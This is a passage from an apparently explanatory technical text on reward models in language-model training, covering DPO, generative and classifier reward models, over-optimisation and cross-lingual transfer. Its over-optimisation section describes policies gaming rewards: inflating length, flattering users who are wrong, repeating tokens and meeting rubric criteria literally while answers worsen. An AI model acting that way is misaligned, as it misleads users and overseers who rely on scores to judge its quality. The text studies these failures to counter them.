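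Sun and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts, which would put scores for different prompts on the same scale. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how quality varies, these pairs differ more in quality on average than pairs of answers to the same prompt, so annotators should mislabel fewer of them. But it would be hard to write instructions for these comparisons, because an annotator would have to decide, for example, whether advice about a presentation is better as advice than a story about a frog is as a story.

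### Three kinds of reward model

The model described so far is a classifier reward model. Developers can also get a score from the policy's own probabilities (an implicit reward model) or from a language model that writes out a judgement (a generative reward model).

| | Classifier | Implicit | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A prompt and one answer | A prompt and one answer | A prompt, one or more answers, and usually instructions for judging |
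| Output | One number | One number, calculated from two models' probabilities for the answer | A written judgement containing scores or a choice |
| Cost of judging | One reading by one model | One reading by each of two models | Often hundreds of generated tokens |
| Main weakness | Picks up superficial patterns, such as length | Depends heavily on exact wording | Slow, and the written scores can be coarse or unusable |

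### The reward inside a policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the goal of reinforcement learning in RLHF, which is to find a policy π that earns a high average reward without moving far from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it was before this stage. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average, over answers drawn from π, of

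r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Now define another policy, π_r, by making each answer more or less probable according to its reward:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

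Substituting this expression for r changes the quantity to maximise to β log Z(x) minus β times the average of log(π(y|x) ÷ π_r(y|x)). That average is the KL divergence between π and π_r, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical. So π_r is the best policy for the reward r.

The rearranged equation expresses the reward in terms of its own best policy. Nobody can calculate Z(x) exactly, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula just as f(x) did. This leaves a loss that contains only the policy and its reference:

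loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) ÷ π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) ÷ π_ref(y_l|x)))

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has tripled the probability of the warm reply and halved that of the blunt one. Their implicit scores are 0.11 and −0.07, and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the warm reply is 0.54. Further training on the pair would keep raising the warm reply's probability relative to the blunt one's. DPO is much simpler to run than reinforcement learning because the policy doesn't have to write new answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective.

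Afterwards, a developer can use the same ratio of probabilities to score any answer, but these scores tend to be less accurate than a classifier's. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with the same loss, on UltraFeedback, the English dataset with labels from GPT-4. They measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score.

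| Test pairs | Classifier | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same, with answers paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |

One possible explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose answer is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model picked out the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs but never produced one itself.

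They trace the problem to wording instead. Making "I agree" more probable makes other ways of starting the sentence, such as "Absolutely", less probable, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer can score lower. In a small experiment where the chosen answers expressed agreement, the classifier ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit model ranked only about 2% of them correctly. A translation changes nearly every token, so an implicit reward model is a risky choice for carrying English preferences into another language. But the classifier also lost almost nine percentage points on the reworded answers, and the implicit model's lead in mathematics and programming shows that factors other than wording also matter.

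### Reward models that reason before scoring

A generative reward model can work through a problem in writing before it scores an answer, for example by checking a calculation, whereas a classifier produces its score in a single pass. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model they built at the Chinese company DeepSeek. It writes criteria suited to the prompt, criticises each answer against them, and then gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the answer labelled best got the highest score and −1 when it didn't.

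A classifier gives a response the same score every time, while DeepSeek-GRM can write different criteria on each attempt. Adding up the scores from 32 attempts raised its average result on four sets of tests from 67.9 to 71.0, and using a second model to discard poor critiques raised it to 72.8. Some of that gain only makes up for the randomness of the attempts, since a single judgement without random sampling scored 69.9. A classifier built from the same base model scored 68.6 overall but was clearly better on tasks with checkable answers, scoring 66.7 to DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8.

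*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed results for several kinds of reward model, all starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model and trained on the same data. The classifier matched the labels better on new examples from the training datasets. On RM-Bench, the English benchmark that varies the length and formatting of answers, the generative model scored 81.3% and the classifier 75.7%. The gap was wider, at 75.9% to 61.6%, when the wrong answer was the longer or more formatted one.

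Lee and colleagues also combined the two in LatentRM, which writes out its reasoning for a classifier to read and turn into a number for each answer. Training rewards reasoning that makes the classifier's ranking more accurate. LatentRM scored 82.8% on RM-Bench. On a set of tasks with checkable answers, it scored 72.1%, compared with 65.8% for the plain classifier and 64.0% for the generative model. The team ran each experiment only once, but the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from the reasoning, and that expressing the verdict as a number in written text works poorly.

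Generative models may also perform better when trained on mixed data. Wang and colleagues' classifier did worse when trained on the English and multilingual parts of HelpSteer3-Preference together. Their generative model, trained on the same combination, scored 82.7% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, about four and six percentage points above the classifier. However, the two started from different base models because the generative method had failed with the classifier's base model.

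The main drawback of written judgements is the amount of computing they need. Wang and colleagues estimate that one written judgement takes over 100 times as much computing as a classifier's score, even without repeated voting, and reinforcement learning needs a very large number of scores. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes a way to save computing by having the model write out its reasoning only when it is uncertain.

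Written verdicts can also be hard to use. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long answers, three models fine-tuned as judges gave invalid scores 47%, 71% and 74% of the time. Most of the best reward models there were classifiers, although generative models led on reasoning. Other generative models only pick the better answer, and *RRC* (2026) proposes turning such rankings into rewards for reinforcement learning.

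Generative reward models are convenient for multilingual use because a developer can write into the instructions that the reader is Korean and expects a certain level of politeness, without collecting new comparison pairs. The resulting judgements may not match what Korean readers prefer.

### One score for people who disagree

Sun and colleagues set out the conditions under which the Bradley-Terry formula describes human choices. Every answer must have one true score, each annotator must perceive that score with some personal error, and the difference between the errors on two answers must follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. The exact shape of the curve matters little, because a normal distribution gives a slightly different formula and, Sun and colleagues argue, a reward model only has to put answers in the right order.

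The assumption of a single scale is much stronger. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 70% of people prefer answer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, then 84% must prefer A to C, because the odds multiply. But people might judge A against B on tone, B against C on accuracy, and A against C on length, and end up preferring C to A. No set of scores can represent that cycle, since A would have to score higher than itself.

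Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair, when the actual split is two to one.

Disagreement among annotators can do harm even when their preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose 70% of annotators belong to a group in which nine out of ten prefer a plain refusal to a softer one, while nine out of ten of the remaining annotators prefer the softer refusal.

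| Annotators | Share preferring the plain refusal | Best-fitting score difference (plain minus soft) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group alone | 90% | +2.20 |
| Smaller group alone | 10% | −2.20 |
| Both groups together | 66% | +0.66 |

The reward model trained on everyone's judgements matches neither group's preferences. It fits the smaller group's consistent taste as noise around a mild general preference for plain refusals. Training a policy on its scores therefore favours the answer that 90% of the smaller group dislike. Collecting more judgements in the same proportions would only estimate the score difference of 0.66 more precisely. If the smaller group supplied 5% of the judgements, the difference would rise to 1.82, close to what the larger group would produce alone.

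A reward model can in principle avoid this averaging when the groups speak different languages. It can recognise that a prompt is in Korean, and with enough Korean pairs it could learn to prefer softer refusals in Korean and plain ones in English. With few or no Korean pairs, its scores for Korean answers depend mostly on what it learned from English. Korean speakers also disagree among themselves, and the model can't detect those differences from the language of the prompt.

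One response is to train a separate reward model for each group, or to give a single model the annotator's group as an extra input. In the example, either method would recover the differences of +2.20 and −2.20. But somebody has to define the groups and record which one each annotator belongs to, and there are fewer pairs to train on for each group. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model trained on fewer pairs keeps more of its base model's leanings.

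Another reply is to predict a probability distribution over possible scores for each answer instead of one number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops such a model and shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case of it. A distribution with two peaks could represent a refusal that some people like and others find rude.

However, the data must contain evidence of those two peaks. A 66% preference could come from two opposed groups or from a single population in which everyone is unsure, and even a thousand votes from different people on that pair would look the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to follow the same annotators across several pairs and see whether those who prefer the plain refusal once tend to do so again. Reinforcement learning also still needs a single number for each answer, so the developer has to choose between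 the average of the distribution, which favours the larger group, and a value near the bottom, which favours answers that few people strongly dislike.

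## How the score changes the language model

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the language model unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Suppose the language model is equally likely to give the user with the presentation the warm reply or the blunt one, and the reward model scores the warm one higher. With two replies, the user sees the warm one unless both are blunt, so its probability rises from 50% to 75%. With four replies, it rises to 94%. Only the order of the scores matters, not how far apart they are.

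Each reply costs n times as much to produce, so developers usually prefer to train the language model itself.

### What training aims for

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the aim is a high average score minus a penalty, the average of β log(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)), for moving away from the reference model. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

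If the reference model again writes the warm reply (score 1.2) and the blunt one (score 0.4) equally often, the odds between them start at 1:1. With β at 0.5, the score gap of 0.8 multiplies those odds by e^(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = e^1.6, or about 4.95, so the best policy writes the warm reply 83% of the time. Writing it every time would raise the average score by 0.40 but add a penalty of 0.35, for a net gain of 0.05. At 83%, the score rises by 0.27 and the penalty is 0.12, for a net gain of 0.15.

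A smaller β allows more change. The warm reply's share is over 99.9% at β = 0.1 but only 60% at β = 2. The result also depends on the reference model, because the formula multiplies that model's odds. If the reference model wrote the warm reply 1% of the time, β = 0.5 would raise that reply's share to only about 5%. A model that almost never softens a refusal in Korean would therefore change little under this penalty, even if the reward model scored softer refusals higher.

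### One step of reinforcement learning

Nobody can list every possible answer and reweight it, so the training algorithm works from samples. In one common method, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. Here are four replies to the user with the presentation:

| Reply | Score | Score minus group average | Divided by the standard deviation |
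|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, with useful steps | 1.2 | +0.6 | +1.34 |
| Warm but vague | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.45 |
| Blunt | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.45 |
| Off the subject | 0.0 | −0.6 | −1.34 |

The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make the first two replies more probable and the last two less probable, weighting the first and last most heavily. It does the same for many other prompts, and then the updated policy writes new replies.

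The last column shows the version used in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. A related method, RLOO, compares each score with the average of the other answers' scores, which would make every number in the third column a third larger. PPO, an older method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, instead trains an additional model to predict the score.

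Subtracting the average removes anything that all the answers to a prompt have in common. If the four scores were 101.2, 100.8, 100.4 and 100.0, the last two columns would be the same. Preference pairs don't determine the general level of scores on a prompt, but this method doesn't use that level. If the answers to a Korean prompt all score two points lower than their English equivalents, the update is the same. But if one group contains answers in two languages, any score offset between the languages remains and can draw the policy towards one of them.

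Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, small score differences that may be little more than noise can change the policy as much as large ones. For example, scores of 0.56, 0.54, 0.52 and 0.50 would also give the numbers in the last column.

### Labelling new pairs

A reward model can also supply new training pairs for DPO. The policy writes two answers to a prompt, the reward model marks the better one as chosen, and DPO trains the policy on the pair. Repeating this with the updated policy is called online DPO. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 2026) used it to train models to write short stories. Their generative reward models compared each pair of stories twice, once in each order, and the training program discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out.

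Ordinary DPO reuses a fixed set of pairs, which may become less and less like what the policy writes as training continues. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented post-training recipe, uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO so that the scores apply to the policy's own answers.

### When the score rises and quality falls

All these methods search for answers that the reward model scores highly, including answers that it scores too highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when this search goes too far. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy by reinforcement learning or best-of-n.

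The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers differ from the original policy's, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on results with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it also predicted the results with up to 60,000.

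Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Today's base models may need fewer, but Chinese is the only language other than English with more than 2,000 samples in HelpSteer3-Preference.

Random error in the scores can't fully explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same spread as quality, half of any gain in the score would be a gain in quality, and the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise is of a different kind or something else is going wrong. One possibility is that the proxy's score depends on a feature that accompanies quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones.

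Length is a clear example. Answers from the policy trained with HelpSteer3's English reward model grew to more than three times their original length. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, describes the same problem with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, where the policy raised its score by writing longer answers. Answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

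Flattery can grow in the same way. If annotators choose agreeable answers slightly more often than they should, the reward model adds a small bonus for agreement, and a policy can earn that bonus by agreeing even when the user is wrong. *ReCrit* (2026) tries to counter this in scientific problems, where a model answers, reads a criticism and answers again. The model loses one point for abandoning a correct answer, gains one for correcting a wrong answer, and gains 0.6 for keeping a correct one. This scoring requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't stop a model from overpraising a user's poem.

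According to Lambert's course slides, some policies also repeat rare tokens because of quirks in the reward model's training. In one experiment by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of a policy's stories began with the same line at the point where the gold model rated the policy highest. The gold model was itself trained on readers' votes, so a rising gold score doesn't guarantee that readers would enjoy the stories.

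### How far a policy can safely go

In 2022, Gao and colleagues had no neat rule for how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. The average gain in true quality can be at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

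Here σ is the spread in quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original policy cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. More comparisons raise the limit very slowly. With p at 1, increasing M from a thousand to a million raises it by about 40%.

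Aouad and colleagues tested this with proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best gain in the gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M, as predicted, though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The experiments used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of sampled answers, so they don't establish that a trained policy follows the same curve. The researchers also treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons generalise from one prompt to another. If English comparisons generalise poorly to Korean answers, the limit for Korean would be lower even with a very large English dataset.

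The evidence for using a strong KL penalty as a precaution is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early, and the policy was no better at a given distance from the original model. Raychev and colleagues tried five values of β in online DPO, and the smallest, which allowed the most change, gave the best gold ratings. A longer run might have changed the order.

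The policy's size can also affect over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. But when Raychev and colleagues used judges that write out their reasoning, the largest policy peaked around step 130 of 460, while the two smallest peaked near the end. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on length, and correcting for length did not prevent the fall.

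Developers can also average several reward models, so that a policy gains less from one model's mistakes, or stop training when results on an independent test get worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining limits on the policy with improvements to the reward, since limiting the policy doesn't make an unreliable score more reliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises checking the final model against human judgements not used in training. For a multilingual model, developers would need such judgements in each language, because a policy could keep improving in English while getting worse in Korean.

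### Why the more accurate reward model may train a worse policy

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model gave the four replies in the table 0.62, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59. The order would still be perfect, but the best reply would be only 0.015 above the average instead of 0.6. Unless the algorithm rescales the differences, the policy would barely change. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't help if the reward model gives close scores only to the replies this policy tends to write, and widely spaced scores to others.

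Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low variance among the scores of a policy's likely answers makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, treating another reward model's scores as the true quality. Three of the reward models illustrate the result, with all scores on a common scale:

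| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on answers from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, scores close together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training with one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training with the true scores. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. Accuracy matters more for best-of-n, because a reward model that always ranks answers correctly will always select the best of the n answers.

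In the second row, reward models that did well on the existing dataset but poorly on the policy's own answers trained it badly and tended to cause over-optimisation. Multilingual tests could miss this problem, because translated preference pairs also contain other models' answers. A reward model could rank those pairs well in Korean and still misjudge what a particular policy writes in Korean, or give all of that policy's Korean answers nearly the same score.

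*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong score does little harm if it is below the policy's average, because training makes that answer less probable anyway. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help. If the policy already writes that answer often, a fairly good score makes it more common still, and the policy may take a very long time to find something better. In one experiment, the researchers asked a model to follow two formatting rules. When they gave half marks for following one rule, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. It learned both when they rewarded only answers that followed both.

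Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement was below 0.4, and negative in some settings. A measure that ignores harmless mistakes usually predicted the improvement better, but its correlation was also below 0.4.

Generative reward models have the same problem. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before choosing a story agreed with the gold model more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The gold model also gave only verdicts and may have shared their biases. A different model compared 80 pairs of the resulting stories and chose the one from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge 42 times, close to an even split.

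*R-Align* (2026) reports a larger difference between two generative reward models with similar accuracy on standard tests. The reward rose steadily with both, but the policy trained with one kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions, while the other policy's results collapsed. A developer choosing between reward models would learn more from a short training run with each than from measuring their accuracy more precisely.

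### What learned scores are still for

For some tasks, developers no longer need a learned score. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. Feng and colleagues compared such rewards with learned ones in training that mixed mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. Qwen3-8B's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 32.0% to 95.3% with a suitable reward for each type of task, but fell to 0% with any of three classifier reward models. All three classifiers improved its results on a harder set of problems, so the zeros may reflect the format of its answers more than lost ability. But with the task-specific rewards, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 60.5% to 42.4% on the school problems.

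Programs also make mistakes. Shang and colleagues point out that programs usually check only the final answer to a mathematical problem, and that a set of tests can miss a fault in the code. But a rule that compares two numbers works the same way whether the explanation is in English or Korean. Wang and colleagues note that such rules can't cover tasks like storytelling, because no program can easily verify creativity, pace or plot.

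*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its models, describes a division of this kind. The company trained specialist models for different domains with GRPO, using rules and test cases where answers were easy to check. For other tasks, it replaced classifier reward models with written rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and training improves both its answers and its judging. According to the report, this needs only a small number of human annotations, because the model can use its own reasoning to generalise from them. As with other AI-written labels, though, the model's standard for judging answers may come mostly from English.

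A rubric is a list of criteria with weights. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) explains how to turn one into a reward. A judge, normally a language model, decides which criteria the answer meets, and a program adds up the weights of those criteria and divides the sum by the total of the positive weights. For the user with the presentation, a rubric might give 2 points for acknowledging the stress, 3 for practical advice, and −1 for running over 200 words. The warm reply would score 5 ÷ 5 = 1, the blunt one 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, and a rambling warm one 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. A rubric whose only criterion is "the answer is correct" is an ordinary checkable reward.

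Rubrics make the standard visible, so a Korean speaker could read the one above and object to it, but they don't prevent over-optimisation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found that training on a fixed rubric produced answers that scored well without being better, in both short fiction and health advice. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes policies that meet a rubric's criteria literally while their answers get worse overall. One countermeasure is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each step. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics also depend heavily on the judge. A judge that misreads Korean politeness will misapply a sensible criterion about tone.

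Developers still use classifier reward models. NVIDIA used them for Nemotron-Cascade, where larger reward models gave better results on Arena Hard, but those with higher RewardBench scores did not reliably do so. *Rufus-Air* trained its final model against an 8-billion-parameter classifier and subtracted a penalty for length. It used prompts from HH-RLHF, which are all in English, instead of those from HelpSteer3, because the reward model couldn't score answers to HelpSteer3's complex instructions consistently enough.

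## Whether a reward model trained on English can judge other languages

A reward model trained only on English comparisons can often pick the better of two answers in Spanish or Korean. This is an example of cross-lingual transfer, where a model learns a task in one language (the source) and performs it in another (the target) without further training.

The usual explanation is that a multilingual language model represents the same content in much the same way in every language it knows. A simplified calculation shows why this would help. Suppose the hidden state of an answer is the sum of a part for its content, c, and a part for its language, l. A classifier's score is then

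r = u · (c + l) = u · c + u · l

If the content part is the same in English and Korean, u · c might be 1.2 for the warm reply about the presentation and 0.4 for the blunt one in both languages. The language part might lower the score of every Korean answer by 0.5, leaving 0.7 and −0.1. The gap is still 0.8, and the warm reply still ranks first.

Real hidden states don't divide so neatly. A Korean answer's hidden state also reflects its level of politeness, and weights learned from English pairs won't necessarily score that politeness as a Korean reader would.

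### Shared features inside a model

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) looked directly for shared representations. They used DPO to train six multilingual language models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same text. Then they tested the models in 17 languages, using prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and sampling 25 short continuations of each prompt.

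mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of prompts before training and 3.9% after. For Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The researchers think the larger models improved less because training adjusted under 2% of their parameters.

Li and colleagues traced the effect in mGPT to individual neurons. A neuron responds to a particular pattern in the hidden state and, when active, makes certain tokens more probable. Using a toxicity detector trained on English comments, they found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic words and were active when the model continued toxic prompts. Some promoted words with similar meanings in several languages at once, such as words for sex in English, Spanish and Russian. When they manually reduced the activity of these 36 neurons, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175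 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. English DPO had made the same neurons less active in all the languages.

The benefit was larger in languages that mGPT represents more like English. The researchers measured this similarity by testing how often they could use the model's representation of a sentence in another language to find its English version. The success rate had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. Toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's training data.

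This is good evidence for shared representations, but toxicity is a favourable case for transfer because most languages have insults and obscenities with similar meanings. A tactful refusal in one language may have no close counterpart in another. An automatic scorer measured the toxicity, and the researchers did not check how much culture-specific toxicity the training removed. They also cite earlier studies in which training models in English to refuse malicious requests carried over poorly, even to Chinese. Because DPO trains the policy itself, the experiment doesn't show how well a separate reward model would judge answers in these languages.

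### Reward models fitted to each language's own ratings

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested separate reward models. For summaries, they used people's ratings of individual summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They fitted one reward model per language, starting from a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters. For conversation, they used OpenAssistant's rankings in English, Spanish and Russian.

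Then they used every reward model on every language in the task. The Turkish one, for example, scored German summaries. They tried both best-of-n sampling, with 64 answers per prompt, and reinforcement learning. They measured the benefit by the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the result to an answer from the same language model without a reward model. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

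People who described themselves as native or advanced speakers judged some of the results in English and Spanish. The paper's abstract reports win rates of over 70%, but that figure comes from a Spanish reward model choosing between English replies. It won 71.4% of comparisons, against 67.6% for the English reward model. The human results for Spanish answers were more modest:

| Task and method | English reward model | Spanish reward model |
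|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-n | 67.4% | 69.0% |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| Conversation, best-of-n | 52.0% | 56.4% |

Each figure comes from only 100 prompts for best-of-n or 250 for reinforcement learning, so the margin of error is roughly six to ten percentage points. The English reward model clearly improved Spanish summaries, but its 52.0% in Spanish conversation could easily reflect no improvement. The differences between the two reward models are too small to show which was better.

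For the other languages, Wu and colleagues relied on AI judges. The next table compares the English reward model with the one trained on each language's own ratings. Accuracy is the share of new human ratings that a reward model predicted correctly. The win rates are for best-of-n summaries, judged by Google's PaLM 2.

| Language of the summaries | Accuracy, own-language model | Accuracy, English model | Win rate, own-language model | Win rate, English model |
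|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.0% | 62.2% | 52.3% | 56.4% |
| Spanish | 72.3% | 67.9% | 62.4% | 66.1% |
| Russian | 65.7% | 66.3% | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| Turkish | 73.2% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| Vietnamese | 71.3% | 70.8% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

The own-language reward models predicted human ratings better in four of the five languages, yet the English one led to better summaries in all five. Part of the reason may be that predicting whether a single summary is good or bad requires scores at the right general level, while best-of-n uses only the order of the scores for one prompt. In the calculation above, taking 0.5 off every Korean answer's score could turn a correct "good" into a "bad" without changing which answer ranks first.

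The AI judge may also explain part of the result. If PaLM 2 learned its standards mostly from English feedback, it could favour summaries chosen by an English reward model. On Spanish best-of-n summaries, both PaLM 2 and GPT-4 rated the English reward model's choices higher than the Spanish reward model's, while human judges very slightly preferred the Spanish model's. However, the human sample was small, and both AI judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

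### Whether a foreign reward model is harder to exploit

Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained in a different language from the policy's can work better because its quirks are harder for the policy to exploit. A German reward model may have learned to overvalue certain German words that happened to appear in good summaries, and a German policy can raise its score by using them. An English reward model may similarly overvalue certain English words, but a German policy rarely writes those. If this is right, transfer gives some protection against over-optimisation.

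To test the idea, the researchers tried to predict each reward model's scores from only the words in a summary, ignoring their order. The words accounted for 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model scored summaries in its own language, and 63% when it scored summaries in another language. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only two percentage points, and the paper gives no significance test. So when an English reward model scores German summaries, its scores still seem to depend a good deal on the individual words.

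Wu and colleagues also found no clear relationship between how far the policies had moved from the original model and how often they won, and concluded that over-optimisation was not occurring. If the policies weren't exploiting the reward models much, protection from exploitation can't explain a large advantage.

The English reward model was also trained on more ratings, about 14,000, compared with 7,700 to 8,700 for each of the other languages. But the amount of data doesn't explain everything. The Vietnamese reward model was trained on about 7,800 ratings, and human judges preferred the English summaries from a model trained with it through reinforcement learning 66.2% of the time, compared with 61.4% when the English reward model was used.

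Wu and colleagues could not predict which source language would suit which target. They compared the results with 123 features of grammar and sound, and none made a significant difference after they corrected for the number tested. The amount of pretraining text in each language didn't match the ranking either. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that languages similar to English gained most. Wu and colleagues' six languages all have plenty of text, so the base model may have represented them well enough that similarity didn't matter.

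### Translating the training data instead

Wu and colleagues also compared direct transfer with training a reward model on translated judgements. PaLM 2 judged the best-of-n summaries. Over all 30 pairs of different source and target languages, direct transfer won 58.8% of the time and training on translated judgements won 57.5%.

Direct transfer and translation differed most with English as the source, averaging 64.7% and 58.7%. With the other five source languages, the two methods were within half a point of each other.

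| Target language | English reward model used directly | Reward model trained on translated English data |
|---|---|---|
| German | 56.4% | 47.9% |
| Spanish | 66.1% | 63.3% |
| Russian | 70.7% | 64.9% |
| Turkish | 67.2% | 64.5% |
| Vietnamese | 63.1% | 53.1% |

In German, selecting summaries with the translated reward model was slightly worse than using no reward model. This fits the idea that a reward model trained in another language is harder to exploit, since both reward models learned from the same ratings and only the translated one learned from German words. But translation errors could equally have caused the result. Direct transfer also takes less work, because one reward model serves every language.

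Even when the reward model transfers, the policy benefits from examples originally written in the target language. When Wu and colleagues replaced these with translated examples in the first stage of training, the summaries became much worse. Much of the drop in quality came from a mismatch of style, because some languages' examples were mostly news stories while others' included many how-to articles. With reinforcement learning, the drop was usually small.

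### English pairs and their machine translations

Hong and colleagues ran a larger comparison of English and translated training data, using newer language models. They assembled 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained two reward models on each version, one based on Llama 3.2 and one on Qwen2.5, both with 3 billion parameters. They tested the models on RewardBench, an English benchmark that they translated into the same four languages.

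The English-trained reward models were more accurate on average in every language than those trained on translations into that language. In the appendix, the team repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and most of the advantage disappeared. The table gives the English-trained model's accuracy minus the translation-trained model's, in percentage points.

| Test | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
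|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, average | +4.3 | +2.6 | −0.9 |
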